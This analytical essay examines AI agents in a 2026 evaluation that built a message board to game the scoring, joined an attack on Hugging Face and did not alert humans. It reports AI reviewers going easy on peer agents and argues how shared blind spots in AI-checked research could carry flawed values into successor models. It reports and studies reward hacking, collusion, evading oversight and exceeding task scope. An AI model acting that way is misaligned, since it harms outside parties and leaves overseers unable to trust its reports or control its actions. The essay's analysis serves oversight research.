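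The agents also developed rules for pausing work, vetoing plans and naming the owner of a shared file. When one file disappeared and its owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for any veto and then restored the file from a backup. The rules sometimes gave little protection. An agent with a riskier plan gave others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

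Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Certain experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail, so coordinators recruited agents with little budget left. One recruit promised to help, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent argued that the recruit had already lost its chance of a score and that the result would "save hundreds", and the recruit appears to have gone ahead. METR saw several such agents crash or end their own runs while giving the group useful information.

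One of the group's projects grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because agents hoped to find out how the test was scored by looking there. About 700 agents took part, roughly 95% of them running on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

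Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Agents on the board occasionally restrained each other. When one asked whether it should email a stranger for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea and the first complied. But some agents treated the board as an authority in place of the people running the test.

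Isolation would have stopped the joint projects and the sacrifices, and probably most of the participation in the attack. It would not have stopped all the cheating, because many agents had already made the correlated choice to look for ways to cheat before they found the board.

### The check that did not exist

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer for any task. But they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answer and received full marks. METR estimates that from the evening of July 9 until the attack, most of the activity on the board went into getting past this nonexistent check.

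Similar reasoning could explain how the belief began. METR traces it to the published paper on ExploitGym, which the agents had read. The agents' instructions also included a warning that other approaches would fail. Many agents could have drawn the same conclusion from these documents without communicating with each other.

The belief then spread through the board. The agent that became the main coordinator learned from its predecessor's messages that the scoring was strict. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, because they thought having seen one would count against them. A newcomer could pick up the belief from these warnings without reading the paper.

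We cannot separate the two influences with METR's data, because METR selected nearly all the transcripts from agents that had used the board. It would be better to compare these agents with the many thousands that never found the board. If the second group believed in the check just as often, the board did little to spread the belief. Reasoning from before each agent joined the board would also help.

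Most likely, the paper started the belief and the board sustained it. Agents did correct some other mistakes on the board. When some claimed to see a pattern in the sudden restarts of their virtual computers, the restarts they predicted didn't happen, and others quickly rejected the claim. The belief about scoring was much harder to test, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, before it could report whether it had passed. As in a cascade, each repetition made the belief look better supported without adding evidence.

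Agents also had the same ideas without copying them. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, came up with the same idea, and others copied that one. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

The agents' training may also have contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and its technical report on the incident says that some also learned during training to use improvised channels when the tool was off. Training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

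Such a habit stays in the weights after a message board is removed. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI had cleared an earlier board by July 6, and agents created a new one two days later.

### How far the case generalizes

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products, and many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for help.

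But research agents may face similar pressure, because they also work for long periods on problems that may have no solution. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

The group never reached its main goal, a general way to fool the scorer, during the period METR examined. But this does not prove that the agents couldn't have reached it, because many of them, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR could not determine why.

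METR also could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Some experiments required a group, because one agent had to end its run while others recorded what happened. But a lone agent that had never heard of the supposed check could have submitted the answer once it had worked it out.

A separate case suggests that the July board was not an isolated one. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, mostly from June. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the wiki to pool answers on timed lookup tasks. The investigators think these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could read only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so they know less about why the agents cooperated. Axios' *Researchers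 playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours another researcher was finding agents' posts on other sites.

### When one copy writes and another reviews

When one copy approves a flawed training script that another copy wrote, the lab cannot tell from the approval whether the reviewer missed the flaw or noticed it and kept quiet.

METR ran into a related problem in its own investigation. It had too many transcripts to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. One agent had described a harmful action in harmless terms, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR had another Sol agent look again, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved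 the action.

METR found no evidence that its reviewers lied but could not rule it out. Their leniency could have come from a similar outlook, the reasoning they read in the transcripts, or a willingness to protect other agents.

A laboratory could narrow down the cause by planting known flaws in some scripts and varying what the reviewer sees. If the reviewer misses a flaw even when it sees only the script, the likely cause is a blind spot. If it catches the flaw in the script alone but approves the script when the author's notes are attached, something in the notes is changing its verdict. The notes might contain a request for help or just a persuasive argument, so a person would have to read them.

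Using a different model as the reviewer should make silent coordination harder, since different models tend to default to different choices. This offers less protection once agents can exchange messages. The internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated on the July board, though both came from OpenAI and may have had similar training.

A laboratory could also give the reviewer a different goal, such as finding as many real flaws as possible. Anthropic's programming experiment suggests that copies will oppose each other when their instructions conflict. But the truces between Mythos 5 agents suggest that a reviewer might still make a deal with the author. A reviewer rewarded for every objection may also invent flaws.

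No arrangement can completely prevent communication between author and reviewer, because the reviewer has to read the work, and the work can carry a message. A laboratory can limit it by removing comments from the code, choosing the reviewer at random after the author has finished, and blocking other contact between them. It can also have people check a random sample of approved work. If reviewers had noticed a flaw but not reported it in 1% of approved work, a sample of 300 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time, but the people checking would need to be able to recognize the flaw themselves.

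## How a shared error could reach the next model

A laboratory can delete a false entry from shared memory or shut down a message board, but an error in a model's weights affects everything the model does. If that model helps to build its successor, the error may outlive it. The argument that this could lead to a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems, has five premises:

1. AI does much of the research that produces new models.
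2. AI also does much of the checking.
3. The checkers share the authors' blind spots.
4. An error that nobody detects shapes the successor model.
5. This happens faster than people can correct it.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. It also assumes that at least one of the errors is dangerous, and most errors in AI research are not. A badly chosen batch size, for example, wastes computing power but harms nobody. The dangerous errors are those that change what the successor tries to do, such as a reward that teaches it to hide its failures.

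### How much of the research AI does

Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and engineers no longer have to tell it how to reach a goal. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

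Google DeepMind depends on people more. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

People also still choose most of the research questions, and a critic could say that this is the part that matters. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. A judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked such moments, the test measures progress between models and does not show that Claude chooses better than people.

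Proposals for whole projects are a harder test. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The study compared these with the papers the same community published in 2026. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals lower. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the agents had probably not found good directions that people had overlooked.

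The first premise is therefore true of carrying out research and only partly true of directing it. But people who choose the research questions won't necessarily catch the errors, because many would enter later, in a data filter or a grading script that nobody reads closely.

### How much of the checking AI does

Some of the evidence for AI's progress already depends on AI judges. In Anthropic's figures, one Claude judge decided whether each coding session had succeeded, and another decided whether a model's next step was better than the researcher's. The second judge could see how the session had turned out, which gave it some evidence beyond its own opinion. If Claude overlooks the same mistakes when it judges a session that it makes when it writes code, the reported success rate for coding sessions will be too high.

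Human review is already a bottleneck, so laboratories have a strong reason to hand more of the checking to AI. They could still keep people for the judgments that AI makes badly, which appear to include choosing between safety proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

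The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other work, scored close to 50%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Only a score below about 40% would be good evidence that a model prefers the worse proposals rather than was unlucky.

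The test may underestimate what models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

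Human judgment was not a very reliable standard either. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and the final selection of pairs raised it further. Laboratories can keep people in charge of such decisions, but good judgment required several experts to confer, which would be hard to arrange for thousands of proposals a week. The second premise is already partly true, and it will become truer unless laboratories accept a slower pace.

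### Whether AI judges favor models like themselves

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that share blind spots when they answer questions can still notice each other's mistakes when they act as judges. Nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 models to thousands of hard questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which had a key, to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its answers were to the judge's.

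The measure of similarity allows for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they should agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probability a model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

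All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. More accurate models tend to resemble a good judge, so accuracy alone could have produced this pattern. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was weaker but still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

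A laboratory cannot avoid this bias just by using a judge from another company. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, a pattern Kim and colleagues also found on public leaderboards.

The findings are correlations, and the models are now old. The judges also worked from memory, whereas a reviewer in an automated laboratory can run the code, search the literature and test a claim. Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, so a model may catch a mistake it would have made itself. For these reasons, shared blind spots in research are probably smaller than those in the experiment, but a reviewer that finds nothing suspicious has no reason to run a further test.

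Even a small blind spot greatly weakens a panel of reviewers if they all share it. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws in the code and data for a new model. If they err independently, all three miss the same flaw only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose they share a blind spot that contains 15% of the flaws, and each independently misses about 6% of the rest, so each still misses about 20% overall. About 15% of flaws now get past all three reviewers, almost twenty times as many as before.

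Over several generations of models, the difference decides whether a flaw is likely to get through at all. With one serious flaw per generation, the chance that at least one passes in five generations is

- 1 − 0.992⁵ ≈ 4% with independent reviewers
- 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56% with the shared blind spot.

The 15% is an assumption. Nobody has published a measurement of the size of the common blind spot when today's models review their successors' training, and that number matters more to the third premise than any of the correlations.

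### From shared memory to rewarded behavior to weights

An error in the research can pass to the successor through training, though it does not always do so. Suppose an agent tests a new grading model on 50 answers and records in shared memory that it is reliable. None of the 50 answers admits uncertainty, so the agent doesn't discover that the grader gives such answers lower scores. Other agents read the entry and use the grader in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-scoring responses more likely. The successor learns to sound certain when it isn't. Deleting the entry at that point doesn't remove the habit, which is already in the successor's weights. When the successor tests graders for the model after it, it may fail to notice a problem with one that rewards confident guesses.

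How much a shared error grows over generations depends on whether each model inherits its predecessor's habits. In a common form of reinforcement learning, full training multiplies the odds of a behavior by e^(b/β), where b is the extra reward the behavior earns and β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. Suppose a faulty grader doubles the odds of overconfident answers, which start at 5% of answers. If each model starts from its predecessor's habits, the rate reaches 63% after five generations. If developers instead train each model afresh from the same human text, each model's odds double only once, and the rate stays below 10%.

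Developers usually train a new base model mostly on human text, then train it further on data and rewards that older models helped to produce. Training has already strengthened a dangerous habit by accident at least once. OpenAI found that training had reinforced its agents' use of unauthorized channels before the agents set up the July message board.

*Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* tentatively argues that AI systems pose more risk when they improve themselves through new data than when they improve their algorithms, because models get most of their behavior from data. A more efficient optimizer is unlikely to change what a model values, but a new collection of examples of good conduct could.

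#### Subliminal learning

Filtering the data may not remove every trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has nothing to do with the trait. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model, a second copy of the same base model, on those numbers, and the student also favored owls. Misaligned behavior could pass in the same way. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

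A short calculation shows why a common base matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. The teacher's outputs on the number task then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One small training step toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

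ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. By learning the numbers, the student therefore moves at least slightly toward the teacher's weights, and may acquire the trait as well. If the student had started from different weights, Δ would mean something else to it, and there would be no reason to expect the same trait.

Copies of one model meet the condition perfectly, as does a successor made by training the current model further. But the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models with LoRA, a form of training that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a limited correction to them. A setting called the rank determines how complex the correction can be. In one test, the student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. Training on numbers from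 a wolf-loving teacher changed this to 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When training could change every weight, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the instructions around the task. At rank 32, the rate fell from 50% to 13% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction used in training. A laboratory that trains all of a model's weights on varied material is therefore unlikely to pass on much this way. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's larger models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service for customers works.

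Ordinary text can pass attitudes between a wider range of models than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed a favorable view of subjects such as New York City or Stalin between different model families, though only under some conditions. Any model can learn from the meaning of text, so the models do not need matching weights. A laboratory that trained its next model on its agents' reports would be doing something similar, and a reader checking the reports one at a time might see nothing wrong.

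#### Model collapse

An older worry was that training on AI output would ruin models altogether. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text written by the generation before it. The models got worse, losing rare material first. This happens partly because a random sample can miss rare material. If one document in a thousand mentions some topic, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn about the topic, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

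Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depended on discarding the earlier data. In a simple mathematical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.6) times that of the first generation. Laboratories keep their human text and select the AI-written text they add, so collapse of the original kind is no longer a leading concern.

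Neither precaution would remove a shared error, though. Keeping old data preserves what a model might otherwise forget, and selection removes text that the selecting model rates poorly. An error that every copy rates as correct would pass selection and might become more common.

### Whether the work is outrunning correction

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring the pace of research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the growth rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with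 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is sensitive to how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this drop could mean that the index had understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

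Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and 1.9 times as fast with it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

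Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Anthropic had already left information out of the public version of its August report, which said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

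The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling was a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected to build rather than the acceleration it had observed. People outside a laboratory need to know how fast it is progressing if they are to correct its errors, but in this case they learned months later and only in outline.

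Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organizational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview, published on November 29, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors, not a fully automated loop. Both statements could be true if AI was already doing valuable work in October but had not yet lifted progress above its trend. The October finding is stronger evidence, though, because it came from measurements rather than a remark in an interview.

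Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself make errors impossible to correct, but it would make correcting them more work. Suppose people need a year of use to discover a flaw in a model. At the old pace, the company would have built a year's worth of progress on that model by then. At METR's estimate, it would have built nearly two years' worth. The company can reload the old weights within hours, but it would also have to find the code, data and graders that the flawed model had helped to produce, much as it would have to trace the entries derived from a false one in shared memory.

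Correction fails only if the pace keeps rising, which depends on r in the growth model, or if nobody recognizes the flaw. The evidence so far supports a milder version of the fifth premise, that people have less time to find each error than they did a year ago.

### Errors that experiments catch

Experiments and proof checkers can refute an idea no matter how many copies favor it. If a blind spot leads every copy to approve a new optimizer that doesn't work, the loss won't drop or the model trained with it will do badly on benchmarks. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster without failing a set of correctness checks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, measured by timing the code rather than by asking another model.

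Such tests can make up for most of the loss of independence. In the earlier example, the three reviewers with a common blind spot let through 15% of flaws. If an experiment catches 90% of those, only 1.5% of all flaws get through, and the chance that at least one passes in five generations falls from 56% to about 7%.

Flawed research may also slow progress before it becomes dangerous. The best-known source for this reply is the researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, which expects AI-driven progress to be more linear than explosive. Lambert argues that similar agents duplicate each other's work, and that automated research is best at improving one score at a time, while a good general model has to do well on many at once. He also thinks people who control billions of dollars of computing are unlikely to leave whole experiments to AI.

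Goel and colleagues found some evidence that similarity slows learning. They trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes at the start. Near-identical models teaching each other might therefore run out of things to learn.

Lambert's essay is about the speed of progress, however, and does not argue that flawed research is safe. The friction it describes affects some errors much more than others. A mistake that makes a model less capable lowers its scores, which delays the next model and leads someone to investigate, but a mistake in a model's values may not lower any score. If a grader cannot tell an honest report from a convincing but dishonest one, the successor can become less honest while its results improve, and the laboratory will move on to the next generation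 sooner.

### Errors in values and in the choice of measure

An experiment can show that a change raised a measure chosen beforehand without showing that the measure was the right one. Suppose a team of agents judges a model's safety by how often it refuses dangerous requests. Refusals may rise each month, and be measured flawlessly, while the model also learns to recognize when it is being tested. Repeating the experiment would only confirm the rise. In the April 2026 experiment with nine automated researchers, agents likewise found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and people noticed because they read what the agents had done.

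Experiments also miss harms that appear only in conditions nobody tried. A laboratory can train a small model many times and throw away the failures, but it cannot test in advance what happens when a more capable model controls real systems for a year. And if the same grader produces the training rewards and the final evaluation scores, behavior it wrongly rewarded in training will also score well in the evaluation.

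Suppose, for these reasons, that experiments catch only 20% of the flaws in values that the reviewers miss, instead of 90%. The share that gets through is then 12%, and the chance that at least one passes in five generations is about 47%. Most of the danger the argument describes would come from this small class of flaws, and a good record of catching bugs is weak evidence of how often such flaws are caught.

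The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes work from 2026 that addressed part of the problem. In this AI system, agents rewrite their own code while the evaluator that scores them also changes. Alex Iacob, the first author of the underlying paper, says that a fixed test defines progress as well as measuring it. Once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish, it cannot find out what would be better, so the test limits how far the agent can improve.

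The Cambridge system holds the evaluator fixed for a period so that scores remain comparable. At checkpoints, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on trusted examples whose correct marks are known. The system then discards the old evaluator's scores so that agents cannot keep an advantage they gained by satisfying a weaker test.

Graders that developed in this way were 9% more accurate against the known marks for Olympiad-level mathematical proofs. Agents that wrote scientific papers had them accepted about 1.8 times as often as earlier self-improving agents did, but a panel of AI judges decided what to accept. The panel was diverse, which helps, but Goel's results suggest that some of the gain could still come from the agents learning what models rate highly. The result for proofs is firmer because it did not depend on a model's approval.

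The method depends on the trusted examples being correct. Experts can supply plenty of examples for proofs, but it is harder to judge whether a proposal would make future AI safer. Even selected cases produced only 77% agreement among researchers, and nobody yet knows which researchers were right. A new evaluator could pass the checkpoint by reproducing an error in the examples, and every later generation of agents would then train against that evaluator.

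Laboratories could have people write and label these examples without AI help, and keep them out of the shared memory and the training data. A few hundred examples would take people far less time than reviewing all the research. As models began to act in situations the examples did not cover, people would have to add new ones before the next evaluator took over.
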